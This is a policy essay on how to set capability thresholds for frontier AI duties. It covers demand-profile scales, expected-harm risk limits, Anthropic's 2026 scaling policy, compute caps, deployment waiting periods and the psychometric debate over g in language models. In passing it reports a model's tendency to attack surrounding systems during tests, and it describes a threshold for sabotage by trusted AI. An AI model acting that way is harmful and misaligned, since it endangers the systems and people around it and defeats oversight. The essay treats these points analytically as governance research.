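A profile threshold needs scores on several abilities, and those scores must be comparable across models. The OECD's AI Capability Indicators, published in 2025, cover nine abilities, including language, problem solving and social interaction, with five levels for each. They describe the state of AI in general, so a regulator would have to adapt them to classify individual models.

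Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, developed a method for individual models that starts with the test questions. They wrote instructions for rating how much a question demands on each of 18 scales, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science and the ability to model other minds. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to "5+". A classic puzzle about where a girl will look for a marble that someone has moved might rate 4 for modelling other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model applied the instructions to 16,108 questions from existing benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings, and Zhou and colleagues checked a sample against human judgement.

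Fifteen language models then answered the questions. On each scale, a curve showing how a model's success rate changed as the demand rose gave an estimate of the model's ability. Together, these estimates form a profile in the same units as the demands. Unlike a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the profile does not depend on which other models took the test.

Models and tasks are rated on the same scales, so they can be compared directly. In an example from the paper, a model with abilities (1, 2, 4, 2) is given a task with demands (0, 4, 1, 0). The model is predicted to fail because the task demands level 4 on the second ability and the model has only level 2, a shortfall that its surplus on the third ability can't make up for.

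This comparison has the same form as a profile threshold. If experts identify a task that would complete a route to serious harm, the task's demand profile is a natural candidate for a minimal profile of the trigger region. The duty would apply to any model whose abilities meet all the demands. Experts could set this threshold before a dangerous model appears, because they would be rating the task.

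The study also gives some reason to expect models to have differently shaped profiles. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size, while training models to reason at length raised their scores for logic, mathematics, abstraction and, more surprisingly, modelling other minds. A company that builds bigger models and one that improves their reasoning could therefore produce models with different strengths. The scales were only moderately correlated across the test questions, so they seem to measure different demands, although this doesn't show how strongly the corresponding abilities are correlated across models.

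A regulator could not use these scales as they stand. Natural science is a single scale, so it does not distinguish a model that knows virology from one that knows geology. The instructions put every demand of level 5 or above in one category, and many dangerous tasks probably belong there. Zhou and colleagues designed the method so that regulators and others can add scales, including ones for inclinations that affect safety. The scales are meant to have no upper limit, but someone would have to write instructions for the higher levels and check that people agree on the ratings.

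Comparing levels one by one is also only an approximation. Zhou and colleagues got better predictions from a separate statistical model trained on the demand ratings and past results. A strength in one ability might partly make up for a weakness in another, and researchers can test this with multidimensional item response theory. If strengths do compensate in this way, a trigger region based on strict minimum demands would miss some models that could complete the dangerous task.

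The cost of testing is less of an obstacle. Zhou and colleagues removed most of the questions with similar demands and still obtained consistent profiles from the much smaller set that remained. *Scales++* (2025) uses the same kind of ratings to choose subsets of other benchmarks that are cheaper to run.

### Many abilities and few known dangers

The biggest problem for profile thresholds is the number of possible profiles, which is about 100 trillion for eighteen scales with six levels each. Dominance reduces the number of profiles that need to be judged individually. If one profile is judged dangerous, any profile at least as high on every scale also counts as dangerous, and if one is judged safe, any profile no higher on any scale also counts as safe. But dominance quickly becomes less useful as the number of abilities grows.

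Suppose experts know that a model at the halfway mark on every scale is just dangerous enough to trigger the duty, and that anything lower on every scale is safe. With two scales, a quarter of all profiles are above the mark on both and a quarter are below it on both, so half remain undecided. With ten scales, about 0.1% are above the mark on all ten and 0.1% are below it on all ten, so 99.8% remain undecided. The experts would need many more judgements to draw a boundary through these profiles.

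Supporters can fairly reply that real models do not spread evenly over this space. If a model that is strong in one ability is usually strong in the others, most models will be close to the line where all abilities are equal, and far fewer will be undecided. But the more closely abilities rise together, the less a developer gains by using a profile boundary instead of a single score, even though the boundary is easier to draw. Profile thresholds are most useful when abilities are related closely enough to keep the undecided area manageable, but loosely enough for some models to combine dangerous skills at an ordinary overall level.

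Developers also have few examples showing where the boundary should be. Bouyssou and colleagues cite a study that learned sorting rules from 26,187 car loans, 405 of them fraudulent, and detected fraud better than two standard machine-learning methods. Frontier developers have rated only a handful of models as highly dangerous in any category, and no AI model has yet caused a catastrophe that would confirm a rating. A boundary fitted to so few cases would mostly reflect the assumptions of the people who fitted it.

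Rating dangerous tasks instead of dangerous models would supply more examples, though experts would still disagree about which tasks matter and how demanding they are. A policy can also set a default for undecided cases. It could apply the duty to every model that nobody has shown to be safe, which would be expensive for developers, or to no model until experts had identified a danger, which would expose the public to the risk. A middle course would require further tests for undecided models and reserve the strongest safeguards for models that had reached a listed profile.

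Critics also worry that nobody outside the field could understand a boundary through ten or twenty dimensions. That is a strong objection to a boundary that consists of weights and a formula. Jones gives an example from poverty measurement with five kinds of deprivation and two sets of weights:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Fifth | Required total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One set of weights | 0.328 | 0.047 | 0.459 | 0.068 | 0.099 | 0.515 |
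| Another set | 0.136 | 0.114 | 0.409 | 0.148 | 0.194 | 0.536 |

The first deprivation has more than three times the weight of the fifth in one set and less weight than the fifth in the other. A public debate about which set is fairer would be pointless, because both identify exactly the same people as poor (49% in survey data from Mozambique). Under either set, someone is poor if they have the third deprivation and the first, fourth or fifth, or if they have all four of the others. Jones recommends describing such rules by listing these minimal bundles, because each rule has only one such list, while infinitely many sets of weights can produce the same result.

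A trigger region with a short list of minimal profiles would be just as easy to explain. Each profile could come with an account of the harm someone could cause with those abilities, and biologists or security specialists could dispute one entry without reopening the rest. A list of several hundred profiles would lose this advantage. With ten abilities, a region can need as many as 252 minimal profiles, even if each ability has only two levels. To keep the list short, a policy would probably have to leave out combinations that experts considered possible but unlikely, and accept a rougher boundary.

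Supporters of separate thresholds can fairly say that they could list each dangerous combination of capabilities as a separate danger, and the two policies would then cover the same models. The approaches differ most in how they find those combinations. Separate thresholds start from known routes to harm, while a map of whole profiles also shows when a new model's profile falls in a region nobody has tested.

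A company could therefore start with its existing thresholds and add profiles for combinations of capabilities as it discovered them. Each addition would enlarge the trigger region, so every model already under a duty would remain under it. Removing a profile or raising one of its levels could end the duty for some models, so it would be reasonable to require the company to publish its evidence first.

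## The case for triggers other than capability

Neither A nor B is the more capable model, but one may be more dangerous to release. Some critics of capability thresholds therefore want duties to depend on something else. A developer could estimate the harm that each model would cause, or let experts judge each model on its own evidence. A regulator could also limit how quickly companies develop new models. None of these requires ranking A against B by ability, though some need another kind of comparison.

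### Limits on estimated risk

A risk threshold sets the maximum acceptable level of risk, whichever of a model's abilities produce it. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) sets out the idea for AI. In one of its examples, a model must not increase by more than a set number of percentage points the chance that cybercriminals cause a given amount of economic damage.

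To put different harms on one scale, one can multiply the probability of each by its size and add up the results:

expected harm = sum over all harms of (added probability × size of harm)

Suppose experts estimate how much releasing each of A and B without safeguards would add to the yearly chance of an attack. They assume that a biological attack would kill a million people and a major cyberattack 2,000.

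| Model | Added chance of biological attack | Added chance of cyberattack | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02% | 0.5% | 200 + 10 = 210 |
| B | 0.001% | 4% | 10 + 80 = 90 |

With a limit of 100 expected deaths a year, the duty applies to A but not to B.

This order depends on what the experts count as harm. Suppose each cyberattack would also do $50 billion of damage, and the experts treat $10 million as equivalent to one death. The damage then counts as 5,000 deaths, which raises A's total to 235 and B's to 290. B now ranks as more dangerous, although neither model has changed. Someone has to decide how much money equals a life, and whether one disaster that kills a million people is worse than many small ones that together kill as many. A capability index also contains value judgements, in its choice of benchmarks, but they are hard to see and have little to do with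 danger. People outside the field can at least argue about the judgements in a risk estimate.

A policy can avoid such exchange rates by setting a separate limit for each harm, as in the cybercrime example. But this creates a vector threshold based on risks instead of abilities, and A and B are again incomparable because A has the higher biological risk and B has the higher cyber risk.

Risk estimates can include factors that capability scores leave out. D's mixture of skills would add to the estimated chance of an attack that needs both. Safeguards would also count. If filters stopped nine in ten of the biological attacks that A makes possible, A's expected deaths in the table would fall from 210 to 30, and its developer could release A. A model's inclinations, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's tendency to attack surrounding systems during tests, also affect the estimate.

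The probabilities are the weak point. Aviation regulators can require that a failure that would destroy an airliner occur less than about once in a billion flight hours, because engineers can test the parts and have decades of records. Nobody has such records for biological attacks planned with AI. If the experts' figure for biological attacks could be ten times too high or too low, A's expected deaths could be anywhere from 30 to 2,010. The limit of 100 is within that range, so a developer that wanted to release A could probably find a defensible estimate below it.

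Koessler and colleagues accept that risk is harder to evaluate reliably than capability. They recommend that companies use risk thresholds to set their capability thresholds, then rely mainly on the capability thresholds. This seems right for now, since two assessors are more likely to agree on a test score than on the probability of a catastrophe. Companies could use a risk model to justify, for instance, a biology cut-off of 70 instead of 60. They could also use it to define a boundary based on whole profiles of scores, by predicting which combinations would push expected harm over the limit.

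In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that forecasts AI development, would give governments the power to block dangerous models. Lifland sees no way to avoid contested judgement calls about these models, given the current science of risk assessment, but the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the risks and benefits of their own products.

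### Anthropic's case-by-case policy

Anthropic's policy has relied more openly on judgement since version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. Earlier versions tied each capability threshold to safeguards the company promised to have in place. The new version kept a list of thresholds but turned the strictest requirements into recommendations for the whole industry, and separately listed what Anthropic planned to do regardless of its competitors. Anthropic explained that it could not commit to following the recommendations on its own, because if careful developers paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful would set the pace of development.

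Version 3.4, from July 2026, has four thresholds. At each one, it recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety:

| What the AI system can do | What the developer should argue |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
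| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | The same for well-resourced groups |
| Carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely, from a position of trust | It will not do so |
| Automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams | The same for all users, including those backed by leading states, and for the company's own staff; the system is also unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself |

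The third threshold depends partly on how people use a system. It applies when they rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, even if it has only a moderate ability to act independently and in secret. The same model could therefore cross the threshold inside an AI company but not on a home computer. There is still no threshold for hacking.

A developer can argue that a model is safe without deciding whether it is more capable than another. Anthropic's policy leaves the tests and safeguards open because the company says it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations would show that a model had passed a threshold.

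Anthropic's attempts to define its new threshold for automated research show how hard this is. In February, the company kept its old test of whether a model could fit two years of AI progress into one, but it rewrote that definition in April and again in July. There are now two ways to cross the threshold. The first is that models can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost. The second is that progress becomes twice as fast as both the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed much to the research. The second also requires that automation is plausibly the main cause and that further acceleration seems likely.

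In the July revision, Anthropic also decided that AI would not meet the threshold if it made research much faster while other sources of progress slowed enough to keep the overall rate the same. Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

The second way to cross the threshold depends on the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". So even a policy built on case-by-case judgement uses a general measure (the AECI is one example) for its most demanding threshold.

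Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, covering all its public models and any internal ones that add significant risks from misaligned behaviour or automated research. For each danger, Anthropic must assess the risk that remains after safeguards and state whether it believes a threshold has been crossed. It must also explain why the benefits justify the risks, and acknowledge significant risks even when competitors' models are just as dangerous. The chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether the assessment is adequate. If their case for going ahead depends heavily on what competitors are doing, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors.

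Anthropic must get an outside review of a report only if the report covers a model past the automated research threshold and its public version omits too much for readers to judge its conclusions. Since April 2026, the Trust has also been able to request other reviews. Reviewers see an almost complete version of the report and must have no financial interest in Anthropic. They publish their findings and can criticise a decision, but they cannot block it.

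Holden Karnofsky, who wrote the Carnegie Endowment's paper on if-then commitments and now works at Anthropic, defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but pointed out that the old policy was never as binding as it seemed. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned in the text that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

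This is true, but a company has more to lose by rewriting a public promise than by accepting its own argument that a model is safe. When Anthropic was unsure about Claude Opus 4 in 2025, its policy required stronger safeguards. At the higher thresholds today, a similar doubt would lead to an analysis that the company's own executives approve. Williams and Freund welcome the Risk Reports but note that the reports still rely largely on self-reporting. They also worry that other companies will use the update as an excuse to weaken their commitments. On balance, they prefer honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep.

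Case-by-case judgement can also be inconsistent. If Anthropic required special safeguards for A, it could still approve C without them, even though C is better than A at both biology and hacking. A policy could require a company to explain in writing whenever it treats a model more leniently than one that the model dominates. This would make decisions more consistent without forcing anyone to rank A against B.

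Some of Anthropic's remaining firm commitments depend on a comparison between companies. If Anthropic has, or will soon have, a model past the automated research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development until it can make a strong case for safety. If all competitors at that level can make such a case, Anthropic will match their precautions or delay development until it can. Both commitments refer to a single threshold, so Anthropic can apply them without ranking whole companies, but it must know how capable its competitors' unreleased models are, and competitors have little reason to tell it.

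### Caps on computing power for AI research

Zach Stein-Perlman objected to limits on finished models in a comment on Davidmanheim's post, and would instead limit AI research. Stein-Perlman's first choice is a cap on the computing power companies use for this research, followed by a delay before they may use new models for it.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how a cap on the share of computing power used for capabilities research could work. A company logs every job on its chips and converts the hours into a common unit, such as hours on one standard chip. It then sorts the jobs by whether they help make models more capable, and publishes the totals after an independent auditor checks them. In an illustration of how a company currently uses its computing power, 64% goes to capabilities research and 19% to serving customers. A cap of 15% would force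 the company to move most of that 64% to other work, such as serving customers or safety research.

Legal thresholds on training compute count the operations used to train one model. The cap also covers experiments, data preparation and the AI agents that help with research. Applying the cap does not require testing a model.

The cap needs a common unit for chips, which can be as hard to rank as models. One chip may do more arithmetic per second while another has more memory. Suppose a company has 100 chips of each of two types and the official conversion treats them as equal, although the second type is twice as useful for capabilities research. A 15% cap allows the company to use 30 of its 200 chips. If all 30 are of the second type, it gets 60 of the 300 units of real computing power, or 20%.

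Sorting the jobs is harder. Larsen and Dean count any work that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, but admit they have no crisp definition and many edge cases. In supplements on the proposal's website, they say the basic method is not robust enough to verify a slowdown if companies try to cheat, but they think further measures could limit the error to about 6%.

A percentage cap is relative to each company's own computing power, so a company with ten times as many chips as its rival could do ten times as much research under the same cap. An absolute limit would treat them alike, but would depend even more on how different chips are converted to a common unit. If the rule applied only to frontier developers, a regulator would also need a way to decide which companies qualify.

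### A speed limit on AI that improves AI

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed a form of the delay that Stein-Perlman ranks second. His *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) argued in September that companies must slow the improvement of their models so that safety work can keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlines a law that includes a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. After training a significantly more capable frontier model, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future ones, and a government agency could lengthen the wait.

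Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. It can still use a new model for safety and security work during the wait (Parekh, *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, 2026). It has also postponed pretraining its next model from November to at least January, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

A waiting period is easy to measure, but someone must decide which models it applies to. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) describes several versions of the rule. One allows a company to do AI research only with models that are at least a certain number of months old, which can be checked from dates alone. Another also allows newer models if they are no more capable than the older ones, so someone has to compare their capabilities. A third, called a freeze, bans AI research with any model above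 a fixed capability level, so it is an ordinary capability threshold.

Amodei's version requires a comparison, because it covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities". Anthropic's pledge covers each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". Suppose a company's best model is A, and it has just trained B, which has the same average score but is better at hacking than any earlier model. B would advance the frontier if any new strength counted, but not if only the average score did. A law could avoid this question by measuring only how much a model helps with AI research, or by making every new model wait. Making every model wait needs no measurement, though it would also delay the use of some trivial updates.

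The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would start the clock only when a company releases the model to the public. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, summarises the reasoning that a company not confident enough to release a model shouldn't use it for the riskier work of building a successor. Outsiders could also check a release date more easily than the date training ended.

Forecasts suggest that a short wait would not slow progress much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence. The other estimates here come from the project's own staff, so they are not independent:

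| Measure | Milestone | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks (Lifland) |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days (Gould and Bostock) |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months (Lifland) |
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days (Lifland) |
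| 15% compute cap from January 2027 | Very rapid AI-driven progress | About a year (Larsen and Dean) |

The waits have a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. In the figures for the 60- to 90-day wait, Lifland also assumes that it applies to every small improvement. The delay would be shorter if the wait applied only to significantly more capable models. Häggström (2026) calls the 14-day pledge inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude would follow once self-improvement takes off, so the waits would total only 12 weeks.

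A waiting period is also hard to enforce without records of computing power. Lifland's *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) points out that a company could break almost any such rule on chips that nobody monitors. The logs needed for a compute cap would therefore help enforce a waiting period too.

Regulators still need capability measures to judge whether a cap or a wait is strict enough. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines pacing as moderating when developers build AI systems above a specified capability level. An auditor can check a 15% cap without knowing any model's capability, but a regulator can't tell whether 15% is too high without measuring how fast models are improving. A rough general index may be enough, because the regulator would be comparing successive generations of models rather than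 rivals like A and B.

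## What the debate over general intelligence in humans shows

A threshold on a single score works best when one general factor accounts for most of the differences between models. Psychologists have studied such a factor in people, which they call g, for more than a century. Hardly anyone disputes the pattern of test scores behind it. Psychologists still disagree about what g is and what follows from finding it, and anyone who sets a threshold on a general score also faces that second question.

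### Spearman's correlations

Spearman, in *General Intelligence* (1904), compared how boys at a preparatory school ranked in different subjects. A correlation of 1 would mean that two rankings matched perfectly, and 0 that they were unrelated. Three of the subjects gave these results:

| | French | English | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| English | 0.67 | 1 | 0.64 |
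| Mathematics | 0.67 | 0.64 | 1 |

Boys who did well in one subject tended to do well in the others. Even musical talent correlated with mathematics at 0.51. Researchers have since found positive correlations among almost all mental tests, a pattern called the positive manifold.

Spearman's explanation was that every score has two parts. One comes from a general ability that all the subjects share, and the other is specific to the subject:

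score = loading × g + specific part

A subject's loading is its correlation with g. If the specific parts are unrelated to one another, two subjects correlate only through g, and their correlation is the product of their loadings. Factor analysis calculates the loadings from the correlations. Here it gives 0.84 for French and 0.80 for both English and mathematics, since 0.84 × 0.80 is 0.67 and 0.80 × 0.80 is 0.64. The square of a loading is the share of the differences in that subject that g accounts for, about 70% in French and 64% in the other two.

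Three subjects are too few to test the theory, because some set of loadings will fit almost any three positive correlations. A fourth subject, classics, makes a test possible. Its correlations were 0.83 with French, 0.78 with English and 0.70 with mathematics. Dividing each correlation by the other subject's loading gives three estimates of the loading for classics, which should agree if g is the only link between the subjects. The estimates are 0.99, 0.98 and 0.88, which are close but not equal. Spearman saw regularities like this throughout the data and concluded that all these activities draw on one "common fundamental Function (or group of Functions)".

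The strict version of the theory failed because larger and more varied sets of tests showed correlations that a single factor could not explain, as Shalizi (2007) recounts in *g, a Statistical Myth*. For instance, vocabulary and reading comprehension scores are more strongly correlated than g alone would predict. Most psychologists kept g but added other factors beneath it.

### Why positive correlations always produce a general factor

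A general factor appears whenever all the correlations are positive, whatever caused them. The simplest way to see this is through the first principal component, a close relative of Spearman's factor. It is the weighted sum of the scores that varies most from person to person, when the squares of the weights add up to 1:

variance of the sum = 1 + 2 × (sum over all pairs of weight × weight × correlation)

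Suppose a sum gives French and English positive weights and mathematics a negative one. Two of the three pairs then have weights of opposite sign, which reduces the variance. Making the negative weight positive means both pairs increase the variance instead. With equal-sized weights, it rises from 0.57 to 2.32. The same change raises the variance of any sum with mixed signs, so the sum with the greatest variance must have only positive weights. In *Positive Loadings and Factor Correlations from Positive Covariance Matrices*, Krijnen (2004) proved corresponding results for factor analysis, including the versions with several layers of factors.

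Finding a factor on which every test has a positive loading therefore adds nothing to the observation that the tests correlate positively. The factor's size is informative, however, because it depends on how strong the correlations are. If ten tests all have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the first component accounts for 19% of the total variance. If the correlations are all 0.6, it accounts for 64%.

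A large factor doesn't prove that test scores have a single cause. Shalizi generated 1,000 random tables of positive correlations among five imaginary tests, and a single factor accounted for an average of 47% of the variance. Conway, Kovacs and colleagues (2021) report in *Individual Differences in Attention and Intelligence* that g typically accounts for 40% to 60% of the variance in real intelligence tests. Shalizi puts the typical figure nearer a third.

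The choice of tests also affects the result. In Shalizi's first random table, removing the one test of five that fitted the general factor poorly raised the factor's share from 56% to 68%, although the imaginary test-takers had not changed. Shalizi argues that psychologists have done something similar for decades by accepting new intelligence tests only if they correlate well with the old ones. Anyone who built a safety index this way would get a tidier score, but might discard the only test that measured a dangerous ability.

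### Explanations without a single cause

L. L. Thurstone, an American psychologist, argued in the 1930s that the mind has several distinct abilities, such as verbal and spatial ability. Thurstone's methods allowed these abilities to correlate, and if they do, factor analysis can extract a general factor, g, from them. But g does not have to be an ability. Shalizi imagines three skills that depend on separate parts of the brain and separate genes. Good nutrition and schooling would improve all three, so they would still correlate, and g would measure the quality of a child's upbringing. A developer's budget could have the same effect in AI by improving a model's training in many unrelated subjects at once.

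Godfrey Thomson, Spearman's most persistent critic, went further and assumed no large abilities at all. Thomson supposed that the mind contains many small, independent elements, or "bonds", and that each test draws on a random sample of them. Two tests correlate because their samples overlap. If one test uses a share p of all the bonds and another uses a share q, the expected correlation is √(p × q). Suppose French uses 70% of the bonds, and English and mathematics use 64% each. The formula then gives correlations of 0.67 between French and each of the other two, and 0.64 between English and mathematics, which match Spearman's table.

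Shalizi simulated a version with 11 tests and 2,766 independent abilities, none of which had much influence on any test. One factor accounted for 48% of the variance in test scores in the first run and 29% on average over 1,000 runs. The first run also passed a standard statistical test for having only one factor.

*A Gaggle of g's* (Tredoux, 2025) defends Spearman against this argument. Tredoux argues that each bond is already a small piece of general ability, because any bond can help with any test, and that the share of bonds a test uses is the same quantity as its squared loading. Tredoux also objects that hard problems have steps that depend on one another, so solving them takes coordination as well as more bonds. Other critics point out that brain damage sometimes destroys one narrow ability, whereas Thomson's theory predicts wider losses. These are good reasons to doubt that the mind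 works as Thomson described, but his formula still shows that one large cause and thousands of small ones can produce the same table of correlations.

A third explanation, mutualism, is that abilities help one another to grow. For example, a better memory makes it easier to learn good strategies, and good strategies make better use of memory. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues (2006), in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence*, adapted equations that biologists use for species that benefit from one another. In their model, each ability grows quickly at first and then levels off where

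final level = own limit + sum over the other abilities of (strength of help × their final level)

The simulation included 1,000 people with 16 abilities each. The limits on a person's abilities were independent of one another, and each ability helped every other one grow, with a strength of 0.05 for every pair. An ability with a limit of 3 would stay at 3 on its own, but if all 16 have that limit, the help raises each of them to 12. Raising one limit by 1 adds about 1.1 to that ability and 0.2 to each of the others. These small benefits produced correlations of about 0.5 between the abilities, and a single factor fitted the results well.

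Mutualism makes testable predictions about how abilities develop, but the evidence is mixed. Kievit and colleagues (2017), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, studied 785 people aged 14 to 25 and tested most of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies made greater gains in reasoning, and better reasoners made greater gains in vocabulary, as mutualism predicts. Gignac (2013), in *Dynamic mutualism versus g factor theory*, tested another prediction, that g should become stronger as children develop. In data on 5,200 people, g became only slightly stronger up to about age 10, and much or all of the increase came from differences in the number of tests each age group took.

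The most recent of these theories is process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway published in 2016. Kovacs and Conway (2019) explain that many different tests depend on the same executive processes, which keep a person's attention on the task. No single process contributes to every test, but these are involved in so many that a weakness in them lowers scores across the board. In the mathematical version, a person must get through each part of a question separately, so the chances multiply:

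chance of success = chance on the executive part × chance on the specialised part

Two people might each have a 90% chance of getting the specialised part of a verbal question right and a 60% chance of getting the specialised part of a spatial question right. If the first person has only a 50% chance on the executive part of each question, their chances of getting both parts right are 45% for the verbal question and 30% for the spatial one. If the second person has a 95% chance on the executive part, theirs are 86% and 57%. The gap between verbal and spatial results is almost twice as wide for the second person, even though both have the same specialised skills. Executive processes act as a bottleneck that partly hides the first person's strengths.

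This would explain why people's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best. The theory's main weakness is that it doesn't yet specify what the executive processes are. Conway and colleagues admit that the original version treated them as a black box.

### The case for g

Defenders of g can accept much of this and still argue that the general score is useful. It helps predict school results, job performance, income and how long people live, and it can do so without measuring a single underlying cause. Kovacs and Conway compare g to socioeconomic status, which combines income, education and social position. Nobody earns a high income because of their high socioeconomic status, but the index is still informative. Shalizi, who doubts that g predicts as much as its supporters say, suggests that a score combining intelligence, fitness and good looks might predict success in life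 even better.

Another argument is that g does not depend much on which tests are chosen, as long as they are varied. Kovacs and Conway cite a comparison of large, diverse sets of tests that yielded practically identical general factors. They reject g as a cause, so they had no reason to exaggerate its stability. Shalizi's warning that different tests will generally give different factors is fair for narrow sets. The result for diverse sets would not justify an index made up mostly of programming and mathematics tests.

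Most psychologists no longer feel they have to choose between Spearman and Thurstone. *Introduction to the Special Section on Cognitive Abilities* (2004) describes a wide consensus that abilities form a hierarchy, with g at the top and more specific abilities below. It adds that specific abilities improve long-term forecasts. This favours using a general score and a profile together, since each contains information the other lacks.

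### Different profiles behind the same score

Two people with the same g can have very different strengths. Spearman noticed that the best musician in the school was far from the top in other subjects. In the simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, one person could score well overall because of an exceptional memory, another because of a gift for language, and a third because they had no serious weakness.

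The loading determines how large such differences tend to be. Suppose a test has a loading of 0.7, so that g accounts for about half the variance in scores. Suppose also that both g and the test use the IQ scale, on which the average is 100 and about two-thirds of people score between 85 and 115. People with a g of 115 will average 110.5 on the test, but about one in six of them will score above 121 and one in six below 100. If a test score of 121 were the dangerous level, a cut-off on g low enough to catch the first group would also catch the second, who are no better than average at the dangerous task.

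Supporters of a general cut-off would therefore need to show that the general score has a high loading on the dangerous ability itself, not just a high average loading across many other tests.

### Weaker correlations among high scorers

Spearman later proposed that g matters less at higher levels of ability, and called this the law of diminishing returns. If the law is right, a general score predicts a person's particular strengths least well at the top of the scale, where a capability threshold is likely to be.

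In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues concluded that studies had not consistently replicated the effect. They blamed some of the confusion on poor methods, including tests that were too easy for the best test-takers. Such tests bunch the top scores together, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are closely related. In 2019, Kovacs and Conway treated the effect as established, citing a 2017 meta-analysis that pooled earlier studies. The later evidence makes it more likely than not that the effect is real, although pooling studies does not remove a flaw that many of them share.

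Even if the law of diminishing returns is wrong, correlations will be weaker among the best performers than in the whole population, because the best performers are more alike. In Spearman's table, English and mathematics have a correlation of 0.64. If the scores followed a normal distribution, it would fall to about 0.35 among the top sixth of pupils in English. The same would happen among the bottom sixth, so this effect is separate from the law. It matters for thresholds because a rule for frontier models has to distinguish between models that are all near the top. A factor that works well for separating strong models from weak ones may be much less useful for this.

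### Factors that hold in one population only

A general factor describes the people who took the tests, and it can be weaker or absent in another group. Infants' scores on different tests correlate much less than older children's do. Spearman found that results from students at Columbia University fitted the theory less well than results from schoolchildren. He attributed this to specialisation, since students put most of their effort into the subjects that serve their main purpose. He wrote that finding natural correlations requires studying pupils who take every subject on roughly equal terms.

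Developers can also specialise a model by training it heavily in one field, so a factor estimated from general-purpose models might not apply to a model built for biology. The human evidence also cannot establish how strong the factor is in AI models, because they do not share people's schooling, childhood development or executive processes. Researchers have to measure that separately, and again when training methods change.

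A regulator setting a cut-off on a general score needs to know how closely the score tracks each dangerous ability, and whether it still does so among the most capable models and among specialised ones. Many of the disputes about g don't affect this, including whether g has a basis in the brain, how heritable it is, and whether Spearman or Thomson better explained Spearman's table, since both explanations predict the same correlations.

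The causes of the correlations matter when a developer tries to improve a single ability. Suppose a developer trains a model intensively in virology. If abilities help one another grow, as in mutualism, the model's other scores should rise too, and its general score would give some warning. If virology depends mostly on skills specific to that field, the model could become dangerous while its general score hardly changed. Correlations among existing models can't show which would happen, because they reflect how developers have trained models so far.

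## How much of AI performance one general factor explains

Researchers have applied Spearman's approach to AI since at least 2023, with models in place of schoolboys and benchmarks in place of school subjects. Most have found positive correlations between benchmarks and one large factor. Their estimates of how much of the variance in scores this factor explains range from about half to more than four-fifths, and much of that range comes from their choice of models and tests.

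### From three factors to one

Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, found three factors in the scores of 29 models. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, found a general factor that explained 65.6% of the variance. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, notes that the dominant factor in both studies rose with model size and suspects that it mostly reflected size. Burnell and colleagues' sample of 29 models is also too small to settle how many factors there are.

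*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) used a larger sample, the scores of 156 models on ten popular benchmarks. It kept only one factor, because no other explained more variance than would be expected from random data for the same number of models and benchmarks. That factor accounted for 75% of the variance, compared with 40% to 60% in typical human intelligence tests. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76, which means the factor explained more than half the variance in each one.

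A general factor also appears in creative work, which ordinary benchmarks rarely cover. In *AGC-Bench*, Beaty, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) ran 83 models on 67 published tests of creativity and averaged the results within six areas, such as storytelling, humour and scientific ideas. One factor accounted for 81.5% of the variance in the six averages. The factor remained when they controlled for reasoning ability, and when they kept only the tests that a formula can score without an AI judge.

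Kearns studied the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average correlation between parts was 0.64, but the correlation between a test about sports and a logic puzzle about liars was only 0.11. The largest of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance that the five explained together.

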